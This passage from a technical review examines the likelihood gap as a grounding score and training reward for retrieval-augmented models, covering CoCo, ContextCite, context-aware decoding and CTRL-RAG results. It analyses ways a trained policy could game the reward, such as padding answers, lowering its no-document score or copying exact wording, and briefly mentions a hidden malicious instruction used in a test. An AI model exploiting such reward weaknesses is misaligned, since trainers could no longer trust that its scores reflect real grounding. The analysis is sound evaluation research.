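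Their condition matches the one above, where $b$ is equally likely with and without the documents given $a$. Hawthorne and Fitelson also show that two rival measures do better, because adding $X$ to $H$ shrinks them. The simple difference $P(H \mid E) - P(H)$ shrinks by the factor $P(X \mid H)$. The likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly $H$ and its negation predict the evidence, also shrinks.

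The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to the ratio measure. Pitts defends the measure on this point, arguing that the evidence has no bearing on the claim about lions, so the conjunction should get exactly as much confirmation as the claim about swans. That seems right when the gap is used as a measurement, since the sentence about weddings contributes zero. It is less satisfactory when the gap is used as a reward, because a trainer wants the answer with the unsupported sentence to score lower, and the raw sum gives both answers the same score. Whether the sentence stays then depends on other pressures in training.

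The rival measures are hard to apply to long texts, however, because a long text has a tiny probability with or without documents. In the Copenhagen example, the difference in probability is 0.30, and adding a sentence with a probability of one in a thousand would reduce it to 0.0003. Adding a well-supported sentence would often reduce it almost as much, because there are many ways to word the sentence.

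Crupi and Tentori favour a measure that divides the rise in probability by the room available above the starting point:

$$Z = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

(For a fall in probability, the denominator is $P(h)$ instead.) $Z$ would make up for the ceiling. "Australia" and the Copenhagen answer, whose gaps are 0.2 and 5.2, have $Z$ values of 0.22 and 0.30. But for a response of a hundred tokens, $P(h)$ is practically zero, so $Z$ is practically equal to the probability with the documents, which is tiny for almost every long response.

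Dr. Cheap can also try to reduce the penalty for a hypothesis that the evidence counts against by adding irrelevant claims. This doesn't change the raw gap, since a gap of −2 stays at −2 whatever irrelevant text follows. It does help if the gap is divided by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. A gap of −2 then becomes −0.89 for a five-token answer, and padding the answer to twenty tokens improves it to −0.45. Any design that keeps negative gaps and divides by the length of the model's own text has this weakness.

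### Facts the answer has already stated

Both scores use the same preceding answer tokens, so a repeated fact has almost no gap. This is useful because restating a fact can't produce the full gap again.

By the same reasoning, a whole-response gap hardly separates the right conclusion from a wrong one when both follow the right quotations. Suppose a response quotes document 3 on the architect and document 11 on his birthplace, and the two quotations have a combined gap of 9 nats. If it then concludes "Copenhagen", which scores −0.1 with the documents and −0.2 without them, the total gap is 9.1. If it concludes "Aarhus" instead, which is improbable either way and scores perhaps −7.0 and −6.9, the total is 8.9.

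For multi-hop questions, this means that most of the reward goes to finding and copying the two facts, and little to joining them. Tan and colleagues found positive gaps on linking phrases such as "so that's the next logical" in one response, and take them as a sign that the reward encourages reasoning. One response is weak evidence for that, and the gap could also arise because the model would have organized its text differently without the document.

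In training with several searches, Guo and colleagues hide only the latest results, so anything the model copied into its earlier reasoning stays visible in both conditions. A step that relies on that copied text can be well grounded and still score near zero.

### Two documents with the same fact

Adding and subtracting $\log P(y \mid q, E_1)$ splits the gap for two documents into

$$\Delta(y; E_1, E_2) = \Delta(y; E_1) + \Delta(y; E_2 \mid E_1)$$

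where the last term is the gap for $E_2$ when $E_1$ is in the prompt for both scores. The documents' contributions always add up to the total, but each one depends on the order. With invented scores for "Utzon was born in Copenhagen", compare the Opera House question, which needs documents 3 and 11 together, with a plain question about Utzon's birthplace and two biographies that both give it:

| Documents in the prompt | Documents 3 and 11 | Two biographies |
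|---|---|---|
| neither | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| only the first | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| only the second | −4.8 | −1.3 |
| both | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The total gap is 5.2 in both columns, but removing one biography reduces it by only 0.1, because the other supplies the same fact. Removing only document 3 reduces the gap by 3.6, and removing only document 11 reduces it by 4.7. These two reductions add up to more than the total gap.

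Tan and colleagues delete one document at a time and keep the largest drop in log-likelihood. Before any division by length, that drop is 4.7 nats for the Opera House answer and 0.1 for the answer with two biographies. An answer with two sources would ordinarily count as better supported than an answer with one, but the low score makes it look as if the model hardly needed its documents. The result would be the same if the dataset labelled only one biography as supporting, since the other would stay in the prompt as supposed noise. Keeping only the largest drop also means that a response that draws heavily on one of two necessary documents can score as well as a response that uses both.

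Deleting all the supporting documents at once would restore the 5.2 nats, but would no longer show which document mattered.

Low credit for repetition makes more sense when the aim is to reward searching. Yu and colleagues group redundant results with noise because neither changes what the searcher should believe. In Liang and colleagues' trained model, the gap averaged 1.18 nats per token for the first search on a single-hop question and only 0.24 for a further search.

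### Two ways to raise the gap

The gap is the score with the evidence minus the score without it, so training can widen it by raising the first score or lowering the second. The Copenhagen answer has scores of −1.2 and −6.4, a gap of 5.2. Raising the −1.2 to −0.2 widens the gap to 6.2, and so does lowering the −6.4 to −7.4. Only the first change makes the model better at answering from the documents. The second just makes it less likely to give this answer without them. That could be welcome if the model has learned to say that the information is missing, but it could also mean that the model has lost some knowledge.

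The score with the documents can rise by at most another 1.2 nats, or 0.5 for "Australia", while the score without them can fall indefinitely. As a model gets better at answering from its documents, any further growth in the gap for the same answer must come increasingly from a lower score without the documents.

The policy can also change the text. If the biography gives the date, "Copenhagen, on 9 April 1918" has a larger raw gap than "Copenhagen", even though the question didn't ask for the date, because a model without the biography would seldom guess it. Exact phrases and incidental details from a document are easy to produce with the document and improbable without it.

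A change in the average gap therefore doesn't show which of the two log-likelihoods changed. Liang and colleagues report that the average gap per search rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 nats per token over 200 training steps. Better searches would raise the gap, but so would a lower log-likelihood with the random documents. Their model's searches returned the correct answer more often than those of two baseline methods, so better queries probably explain part of the increase. Plotting the two log-likelihoods separately would show how much of the increase came from each.

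## Measurements and decoding tests on models not trained with the gap

Researchers measured likelihood gaps for several years before anyone used one as a reward. Nothing in those models' training favoured a large gap, so the studies are a fair test of whether the gap tracks a model's use of its context. Many of the models are old and small by today's standards.

### Finding words that need context

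*When Does Translation Require Context?*, the 2021 paper that defined the gap for single sentences and words, used it to look for translation problems that earlier work had missed. For each of 14 target languages, the researchers trained a small model to translate English TED talks. During training, each model received zero to three of the preceding translated sentences, so it could later score a word with or without context. The researchers then examined by hand the parts of speech, vocabulary items and individual words with the highest gaps.

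They sorted what they found into five groups. Some words had to match the gender of a noun in an earlier sentence, and others had to match an earlier level of formality, as when a French speaker who has said "votre fille" then says "votre nièce". Some repeated a term the translator had already chosen. Some were verb forms that English doesn't distinguish, since Spanish has six past-tense forms where English has one. The last group was words that English leaves out but the translation includes, as when "I don't" becomes "I don't know" in Turkish.

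As a check, the researchers wrote rules that find such words without computing the gap. The words these rules picked out had a higher average gap than the rest. This check is limited because the researchers had chosen the five groups by looking for high gaps. Still, pronouns and formality were well-known problems, and the search found them without a predefined list. The setting was also easier than RAG, since every scored text was a human translation and every context came from the same talk as the text.

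### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues used tighter controls to test their persuasion score (the average gap for one context) and susceptibility score (the average gap over many contexts). They took 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, from a knowledge graph and collected 50 real and 50 invented names for each. They used templates to generate 600 contexts per kind of fact, split equally among plain, emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of...") and negated statements. Six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, then answered open and yes-or-no questions. To save computation, the researchers compared only next-token probabilities.

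If the score reflects how much the model uses context, it should be higher for contexts that switch the model to the answer they state than for contexts that don't change its answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this difference was statistically significant for 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues found the lower figure surprising and suggest that the models may be biased towards "yes" or "no", or that the answer already named in a yes-or-no question may affect the result. Another reason may be that the score adds up every shift in probability, including shifts that don't change the top answer.

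Susceptibility should be higher for invented names, about which the model can know nothing. It was significantly higher for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility fell only weakly as names became more common in the training data, with a correlation of −0.23. Emphatic wording made contexts more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but few open ones. Negation changed the score for most kinds of fact, but in no consistent direction. On average, the scores behave much as they should, but a trainer has to score single outputs, and a tendency found in about 60% of the kinds of fact leaves a lot of room for error in those scores.

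### Comparison with human judgments

Unlike those two studies, research on summarization has asked people whether a text was faithful to its source. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score called CoCo, which closely resembles the gap. A separate summarization model scores an existing summary by teacher forcing, first with the full source and then with the relevant parts of the source hidden. CoCo is the average fall in probability over the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs. The researchers hid parts of the source rather than removing all of it because an empty source can make nearly every token improbable, which would leave little to compare.

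In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday, and the summary begins "The American". "Monday" scores 0.63, "Augusta" 0.41 and "American" 0.03. The low score for "American" is correct because the article doesn't mention Woods's nationality, even though he is American.

Three datasets include human ratings of whether summaries agree with their sources. The table gives the Pearson correlations with those ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

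| Score | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, relevant sentences hidden | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| CoCo, whole source hidden | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| best of the earlier metrics tested | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The summaries in QAGS-XSUM come from a dataset of very short, freely worded summaries, and every metric correlates poorly with the ratings there. Even a correlation of 0.59 means that CoCo accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

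These figures are only a rough guide to the likelihood gap. CoCo subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it is much less sensitive to changes in low-probability words. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds about 0.01 to CoCo but 4.6 nats to the gap, while a word that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 to CoCo but only 0.69 nats to the gap.

It is also unclear how much the subtraction helps, if at all. *CoP* (2022) compares CoCo with BARTScore, which uses the summary's log-likelihood given the source and subtracts nothing. BARTScore reached 0.71 on QAGS-CNN/DM, well above CoCo's 0.59, and 0.23 on QAGS-XSUM, just below CoCo's 0.24. The two metrics differ in other ways, including which words they count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction.

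CoCo is also biased towards copying. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) compared two sets of summaries and found that CoCo gave higher scores to the set that repeated more of the source's exact wording. The other set was closer to the reference summaries and, according to the paper, often more consistent with the facts.

### Removing parts of the context

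A gap for a whole document doesn't show which sentence mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences that cause a model to make a statement, rather than those that merely support it. The method removes a random selection of sentences from the context and computes the new probability of the original response. It repeats this, usually a few dozen times, then fits a linear regression that predicts the probability (on a logit scale) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the regression is its score. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 repetitions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences mattered much.

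Random removal handles repetition better than deleting one document at a time. Deleting either of the two biographies of Utzon lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.1 nats, but some random selections leave out both, and adding one back then raises it by 5.1 nats. A regression on log-likelihoods would average the two cases and give each biography 2.6. It would describe the Opera House question less well, because a linear formula can't represent that documents 3 and 11 are worth more together than separately.

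To evaluate their scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the response's log-likelihood, which is a likelihood gap. SelfCite, a later method for training models to cite, uses such a fall as part of its reward. On two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, scores from 32 repetitions matched or beat the alternatives, including attention weights, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

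That evaluation assumes that a fall in likelihood is the right thing to predict. Two other experiments depend less on this assumption. In the first, the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context. When the instruction changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. In the second, they asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers were correct, and its judgments were more accurate when it was given only the top-ranked sentences than when it was given the whole context. The second experiment combines influence with a check for support, which is more useful than influence alone because a statement is suspect if the sentences that produced it don't support it.

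### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues used the gap to choose words. In context-aware decoding (CAD), the model runs twice at every position, once with the context and once without it, on the same partial answer. The method then raises the probability of each token that the context made likelier:

$$\tilde P(y_t) \propto P(y_t \mid q, E, y_{<t}) \left[ \frac{P(y_t \mid q, E, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})} \right]^{\alpha}$$

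The logarithm of the bracket is the token's likelihood gap. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the gap counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. After the multiplication, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues' example is a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA, a model from early 2023, still answers "Two" from memory. Suppose that "Two" has a probability of 0.50 with the document and 0.80 without it, while "Three" has 0.40 and 0.05. Treating all other tokens as one, these invented numbers give:

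| $\alpha$ | Two | Three | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for conflicts between a document and the model's memory. For LLaMA-30B's summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, a classifier's score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The gains on conflicts were larger. On NQ-Swap, which consists of real questions with passages altered to give a different answer, the same model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the unaltered passages, it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%.

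These results depend on the models available at the time. LLaMA-30B had no instruction tuning and made poor use of documents to begin with. The larger FLAN-T5 model, which was instruction-tuned and already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap, gained only 4 points on that test and lost 3 on the unaltered passages.

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the news experiments with eight models and largely confirmed the results. Xu then tested summaries that have to answer a particular question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average factual-consistency score from 89.1 to 93.3 but lowered the word overlap with the reference summaries from 29.1 to 27.9. A second dataset, built from debates, showed the same trade-off. Xu suspects that close attention to the source's content doesn't help when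 the references are heavily reworded. Running the model a second time also slowed generation from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token.

### Irrelevant and wrong contexts

CAD favours whatever the context makes more likely, which is sensible only if the context is reliable. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first tested which questions each model could answer without documents, then gave it right or wrong contexts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, with ordinary decoding before the arrow and CAD at $\alpha = 1$ after it.

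| Model | Context right, memory wrong | Context wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 4.5 → 0.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 5.3 → 0.3 | 82.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 86.0 → 36.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 93.8 → 72.5 |

When the context is wrong, CAD almost never gives the right answer, but ordinary decoding hardly does better. If the context names Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answer "Lyon" with either method. CAD's losses in the other two columns are more surprising, because the context there is right.

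Jiang and colleagues trace many of these losses to answers of the wrong length. CAD also exaggerates small differences in how likely the model is to stop. Llama3-8B gave the right country for a question about pyramids but then kept copying the sentence from the document, Qwen2.5-7B cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. Exact matching counts the Llama3-8B answer as wrong despite the correct country, but a more lenient score for word overlap fell too.

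With better settings the damage is much smaller. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, chose $\alpha$ on separate questions and tested six instruction-tuned models. CAD gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict common knowledge and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. The losses were larger where the model already gave its answer a high probability without the passage. The ceiling on the gap explains this, since such an answer can gain little, while a rival with a tiny starting probability can gain far more and overtake it. The researchers' remedy keeps the answer from ordinary decoding if it appears in the passage and uses contrastive decoding only if it does not. This gained 12.5 points on the contradicting passages and 2.3 on the ordinary ones.

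*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which contrasting the scores with and without a passage produces a mistake. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model correctly answers "Michael Gambon", both without any document and with a passage that names Gambon. With the same passage and context-aware decoding (CAD), it answers "Richard Harris", the actor who died.

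Several successors vary $\alpha$ during generation. According to *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), AdaCAD sets it at each token based on how far the two distributions differ, while another method, DVD, contrasts several documents and gives more weight to those that seem useful. In the *Accept or Repair* experiments, AdaCAD avoided the loss on ordinary passages but gained only 3.2 points on contradicting ones, less than half of CAD's gain.

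Irrelevant documents are the more common problem in RAG. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques for controlling the use of context, including two contrastive ones, on up to 11 models. The contrastive method designed to resist irrelevant passages did so, but followed contradicting passages less well. None of the seven handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well, and on the two more realistic datasets their average gain across all passages was close to zero. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about images. Contrasting the top search result with no result beat most other decoding methods when the search results were good, but its performance fell significantly as the results got worse.

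### What a fixed model can't show

Of these tests, context-aware decoding (CAD) is the closest to training on the gap. Suppose a trainer rewards a one-token answer with its gap, holds the two scores fixed, and adds a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that keeps the policy near its original distribution with the documents. The best distribution under this objective is exactly the CAD formula with $\alpha = 1/\beta$. A weak penalty therefore corresponds to a large $\alpha$, so a gap reward could favour the kinds of answers CAD gives when it fails at large $\alpha$. The comparison is only rough because GRPO rescales rewards, answers are usually longer than one token, and a trainer can add a reward for correctness.

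Decoding also does not change the weights, so experiments on a fixed model cannot show how often training would widen the gap by lowering the score without the documents.

The correlations with human judgment have a similar limit. CoCo's correlation of 0.59 comes from summaries by systems that weren't trained to score well on CoCo. A system trained to raise CoCo could copy more of the source's wording, which could increase its scores without improving people's ratings. Testing this requires training a system on CoCo and measuring grounding without using the model's own likelihoods.

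## The main training experiment: question answering among noisy documents

The training experiment closest to the Opera House example is CTRL-RAG, which Tan and colleagues at Ant Group published in March 2026. They gave models questions with long lists of documents and rewarded responses that became less likely when a supporting document was removed from the prompt. They call this the Contrastive Likelihood Reward (CLR). They also trained models with rewards for correct answers and correct citations, so their results show whether the likelihood gap adds anything to simpler rewards.

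### Building the reward

Write $D$ for the documents in the prompt, $D^+$ for those that the dataset labels as supporting, and $S(y \mid D)$ for the log-likelihood of the response $y$ given the question and the documents. The trainer computes this score with all the documents present. It then removes one supporting document, scores the same response again, puts the document back and repeats this with the next one. The evidential contribution is the largest drop:

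$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \max_{d \in D^+} \left[ S(y \mid D) - S(y \mid D \setminus \{d\}) \right]$$

The trainer sets drops of 1 nat or less to zero and divides the rest by the square root of the response's length $T$ in tokens:

$$R_{\text{CLR}}(y) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(y) > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nothing here checks whether the answer is right, so Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid reward. It rescales the CLR scores within each group of rollouts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies the result by 1 if the reference answer $y^*$ appears in the response and by 0 if it doesn't:

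$$R_{\text{hybrid}}(y) = \frac{R_{\text{CLR}}(y) - \min}{\max - \min} \times \mathbf{1}[\,y^* \text{ appears in } y\,]$$

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, this check ignores the reasoning.

The three invented answers from earlier illustrate the steps. For the short Copenhagen answer, removing document 3 lowers the log-likelihood by 3.6 nats, and removing document 11 lowers it by 4.7. The total gap for the 20-token version was 0.8 nats larger. The table relies on the assumptions that this extra 0.8 nats depends entirely on document 11 and that document 3 is the only supporting document for "Australia".

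| Step | Copenhagen, 5 tokens | Copenhagen, 20 tokens | "Australia", 1 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop without document 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Drop without document 11 | 4.7 | 5.5 | – |
| Largest drop | 4.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| After the threshold | 4.7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Divided by $\sqrt{T}$ | 2.10 | 1.23 | 0 |

The answer "Australia" is correct but gets no reward, because the model was almost as likely to produce it without the document. If all eight rollouts for that question score zero, the question gives GRPO no training signal.

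### Correct answers with no reward

The rescaling has no effect when CLR is used alone, because GRPO's formula cancels any shift or stretch of a group's rewards. It matters in the hybrid because it happens before the multiplication and determines which response starts from zero.

Suppose a group consists of the two Copenhagen answers and a wrong one, "Utzon was born in Aalborg", based on the biography's mention of the town where he grew up. If the wrong answer's largest drop is 3.9 nats, its CLR score is 1.74.

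| Rollout | CLR | Rescaled | Hybrid reward | Advantage | Advantage without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 5 tokens | 2.10 | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +1.15 |
| Copenhagen, 20 tokens | 1.23 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aalborg | 1.74 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.29 |

The longer Copenhagen answer is correct and draws on both documents, but it has the lowest CLR score in its group. It therefore earns the same reward as the wrong answer, and the update makes both less likely by the same amount. Multiplying the unscaled scores by correctness would have avoided this. The problem arises when every rollout draws on the documents, which is the goal of the training. If some rollout falls below the threshold, that rollout gets the zero instead.

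CLR alone has a different fault in this example, since it gives "Aalborg" a higher reward than the longer correct answer.

Keeping only the largest drop can also give full credit for using one of two needed documents. Suppose two correct rollouts have 16 tokens each. One takes the architect from document 3 and the birthplace from document 11, and removing these documents lowers the log-likelihood by 6 and 8 nats, respectively. The other supplies the architect's name from memory and uses only document 11, so the drops are 0.2 and 8 nats. Both earn a reward of $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$. A reward based on the average drop would give them 1.75 and 1.03, and a citation reward would give 1 and 0.5 if each rollout cited the documents it used.

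### Models, data and tests

Tan and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open-weight models from Alibaba. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first trained both models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The 74,109 examples came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

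About 10,000 questions from the same two datasets remained for reinforcement learning. Of those selected for training, 90% were questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, and 10% were ones it had answered correctly in all eight. That 10% is more useful for CLR than for an accuracy reward, because CLR can still rank eight correct rollouts by how much they depend on the documents.

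For CLR training, Tan and colleagues also kept only questions whose log-probabilities had a standard deviation above 10. This guarantees that there are differences for the reward to measure, but it makes the rewards harder to compare with each other, because if the other runs used an unfiltered set, part of any difference in results could come from the questions. They trained with GRPO in groups of eight rollouts and left out the KL penalty because it had made trial runs collapse.

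The tests covered three multi-hop datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA), two sets of simpler factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA) and the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. Each question came with 30 retrieved documents. A seventh test, PRGB, measures faithfulness to the documents. HotpotQA and MuSiQue also supplied the training questions, so the other five are better tests of whether the training generalizes. Each model answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning ("thinking").

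### Average scores

The table gives the average over the seven tests. The second column lists the labels that each reward needs.

| Training | Labels needed by the reward | 8B, thinking | 8B, direct | 30B, thinking | 30B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 81.6 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| SFT, then accuracy | reference answers | 83.6 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| SFT, then citations | supporting documents | 82.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 78.9 |
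| SFT, then accuracy and citations | both | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| SFT, then CLR | supporting documents | 83.8 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| SFT, then hybrid | both | 85.0 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 83.1 |

The fairest comparisons are between rewards that need the same labels. CLR and the citation reward both need to know which documents are supporting, and CLR leads by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The hybrid and the combined accuracy-and-citation reward need reference answers too, and here the hybrid leads by 0.7 to 1.9. (The 79.0 looks like a slip, since the seven scores behind it average 79.4.)

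CLR alone also beats the accuracy reward in all four columns, although it doesn't use the reference answer. This is probably because the supporting documents contain the right answers, so a response that depends heavily on them will usually be correct. The models had also learned to answer this type of question during fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning began.

However, much of that lead comes from PubMedQA. With the 8B model answering directly, CLR scored 75.6 on PubMedQA and the accuracy reward scored 58.2. That gap accounts for 93% of CLR's average lead in that column. The next table gives the leads over the accuracy reward with and without PubMedQA.

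| Lead over the accuracy reward | 8B, thinking | 8B, direct | 30B, thinking | 30B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR, all seven tests | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| CLR, without PubMedQA | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hybrid, all seven tests | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid, without PubMedQA | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

PubMedQA accounts for 58% of CLR's lead across the four columns and 41% of the hybrid's. These gains may not reflect better use of documents. After fine-tuning alone, the 8B model scored 43.0 on PubMedQA when it answered directly and 77.2 when it reasoned first, so it could already get most of the answers from the documents. The reinforcement learning may mainly have fixed a problem with its direct answers, such as their form. The combined accuracy-and-citation reward worked nearly as well, with a score of 74.8.

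The hybrid's lead over that combined reward is smaller but more convincing in this respect, because only about a fifth of it comes from PubMedQA.

On MuSiQue, the hardest multi-hop test, the hybrid beat the combined reward by 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4 points. CLR alone trailed the accuracy reward when the 8B model was thinking (69.3 against 70.5), was about level with it when that model answered directly, and led by two to three points with the 30B model. These gains are modest for a method aimed at multi-hop questions, and they fit the earlier argument that the gap mostly rewards finding and copying facts, with little reward for joining them.

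The results table gives one score per reward and no range across repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much a second run would change a one-point lead. The direction is at least consistent, since the hybrid reward beats the accuracy reward on all seven tests in every column.

Tan and colleagues also compare their models with larger ones that they did not train. The 30B model with the hybrid reward averaged 83.1 when answering directly, against 78.0 for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which has almost eight times as many parameters. PubMedQA again accounts for most of the difference, with the 30B model scoring 78.0 and the larger model 53.2. The larger model scored higher on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, even though only the smaller one was trained on HotpotQA for this experiment.

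### The faithfulness test

In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the facts in the documents so that models couldn't pass the test from memory. They started from facts such as the host country of the 2016 Olympics, had language models write a document around each one, and put a placeholder where the value belonged. During the test, a program fills it with a value of the same type. The document might name Norway as the host in one run and Kenya in the next, and a model that answers "Brazil" from memory is wrong both times.

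The test also adds three levels of noise: documents about unrelated things, documents about similar things, and general statements that conflict with the particular case in the question. The CTRL-RAG tests set these levels to four, four and one, and used three placeholder values per question. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right keywords.

PRGB is therefore good evidence on whether a model used its documents, and it doesn't rely on the model's own likelihoods. These are the scores:

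| Training | 8B, thinking | 8B, direct | 30B, thinking | 30B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.7 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| SFT, then accuracy | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| SFT, then accuracy and citations | 86.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| SFT, then CLR | 88.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| SFT, then hybrid | 89.4 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |

In the table, CLR's lead over the accuracy reward is 1.4, 0.0, 3.6 and 2.0 points, and the hybrid's is 2.7, 1.0, 3.0 and 2.6. These figures don't support Tan and colleagues' statement that their method leads by more than 3 points on this test in every comparison. For the hybrid, the statement is true only in comparison with fine-tuning alone, and in two of the four columns other rewards would also have produced most of that improvement.

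The effect does seem real, though. The English part of PRGB has 3,887 questions, so scores in this range have a standard error of roughly half a point, and the hybrid beats both baselines everywhere. Its gains over the combined reward are larger with thinking (2.8 and 2.5 points) than without it (1.2 and 1.0), possibly because a model that reasons in writing has more opportunity to quote from the documents.

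The keyword scoring may favour models trained on the likelihood gap. Tan and colleagues note that small models sometimes beat large ones on the benchmark because they copy the text word for word, while GPT-4 models tend to shorten a full date to the month and year and are marked wrong. A gap reward encourages exact wording, so some of the improvement on PRGB could come from closer copying. The accuracy reward also requires exact wording, but only of the reference answer.

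Keyword matching also can't detect unsupported additions. A response that names Norway and then invents a detail about the opening ceremony still gets full marks. Because the placeholder values are usually false, a high score means that the model follows its documents even when they contradict its own knowledge. This is the wrong behaviour when a document is mistaken, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge in the CTRL-RAG paper.

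### Which parts of the reward matter

Tan and colleagues tried several versions of the reward for the 30B model answering directly. They compared the largest drop with the average drop over the supporting documents, left out the threshold, and added correctness to the score instead of multiplying by it.

| Version of the reward | Average of seven tests | PRGB |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.6 | 73.8 |
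| Largest drop | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Average drop | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Largest drop, threshold | 82.3 | 78.6 |
| Average drop, threshold | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Largest drop, threshold, plus correctness | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Largest drop, threshold, times correctness | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| Average drop, threshold, plus correctness | 83.0 | 79.5 |
| Average drop, threshold, times correctness | 82.4 | 78.2 |

The plain drop in likelihood accounts for most of the gain, adding 4.2 points to the fine-tuned model. The threshold adds another 0.5, and correctness adds up to 0.8 more.

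Tan and colleagues prefer the largest drop because they think it helps the model recognize which documents are essential. The evidence for this is thin. When the reward doesn't include correctness, using the largest drop and using the average drop give scores that differ by 0.1 points. The largest drop scores 0.7 points higher when the reward is multiplied by correctness and 0.1 points lower when correctness is added. So the weakness described above, full reward for relying on one of two needed documents, doesn't seem to lower these scores much. But using the largest drop doesn't raise them much either, and none of the tests directly checks whether a response used every document it needed.

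The case for multiplying is also weak. With the largest drop, multiplying scores 0.2 points higher than adding on average, but only because of PubMedQA, where it scores 78.0 against 75.2. Without PubMedQA, adding averages 84.2 and multiplying 84.0. Adding also scores higher on all three multi-hop datasets and on PRGB, and with the average drop, adding scores higher overall.

The example with three rollouts suggests why adding could help. If the rescaled CLR score and correctness have equal weight, the longer Copenhagen answer gets 0 + 1 = 1 and "Aalborg" gets 0.59 + 0 = 0.59, so the correct answer now scores higher instead of tying with the wrong one. But a wrong answer can still get some reward, and one with the highest CLR score in its group would tie with a correct answer that has the lowest. Differences this small could also come from chance in a single training run.

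### Reliance on documents

Tan and colleagues also measure faithfulness by reference reliance, which is a model's accuracy with documents minus its accuracy without them. Their final model answers 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, so its reliance is 0.559. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, has a reliance of 0.429, based on the accuracies of 72% and 29% given earlier.

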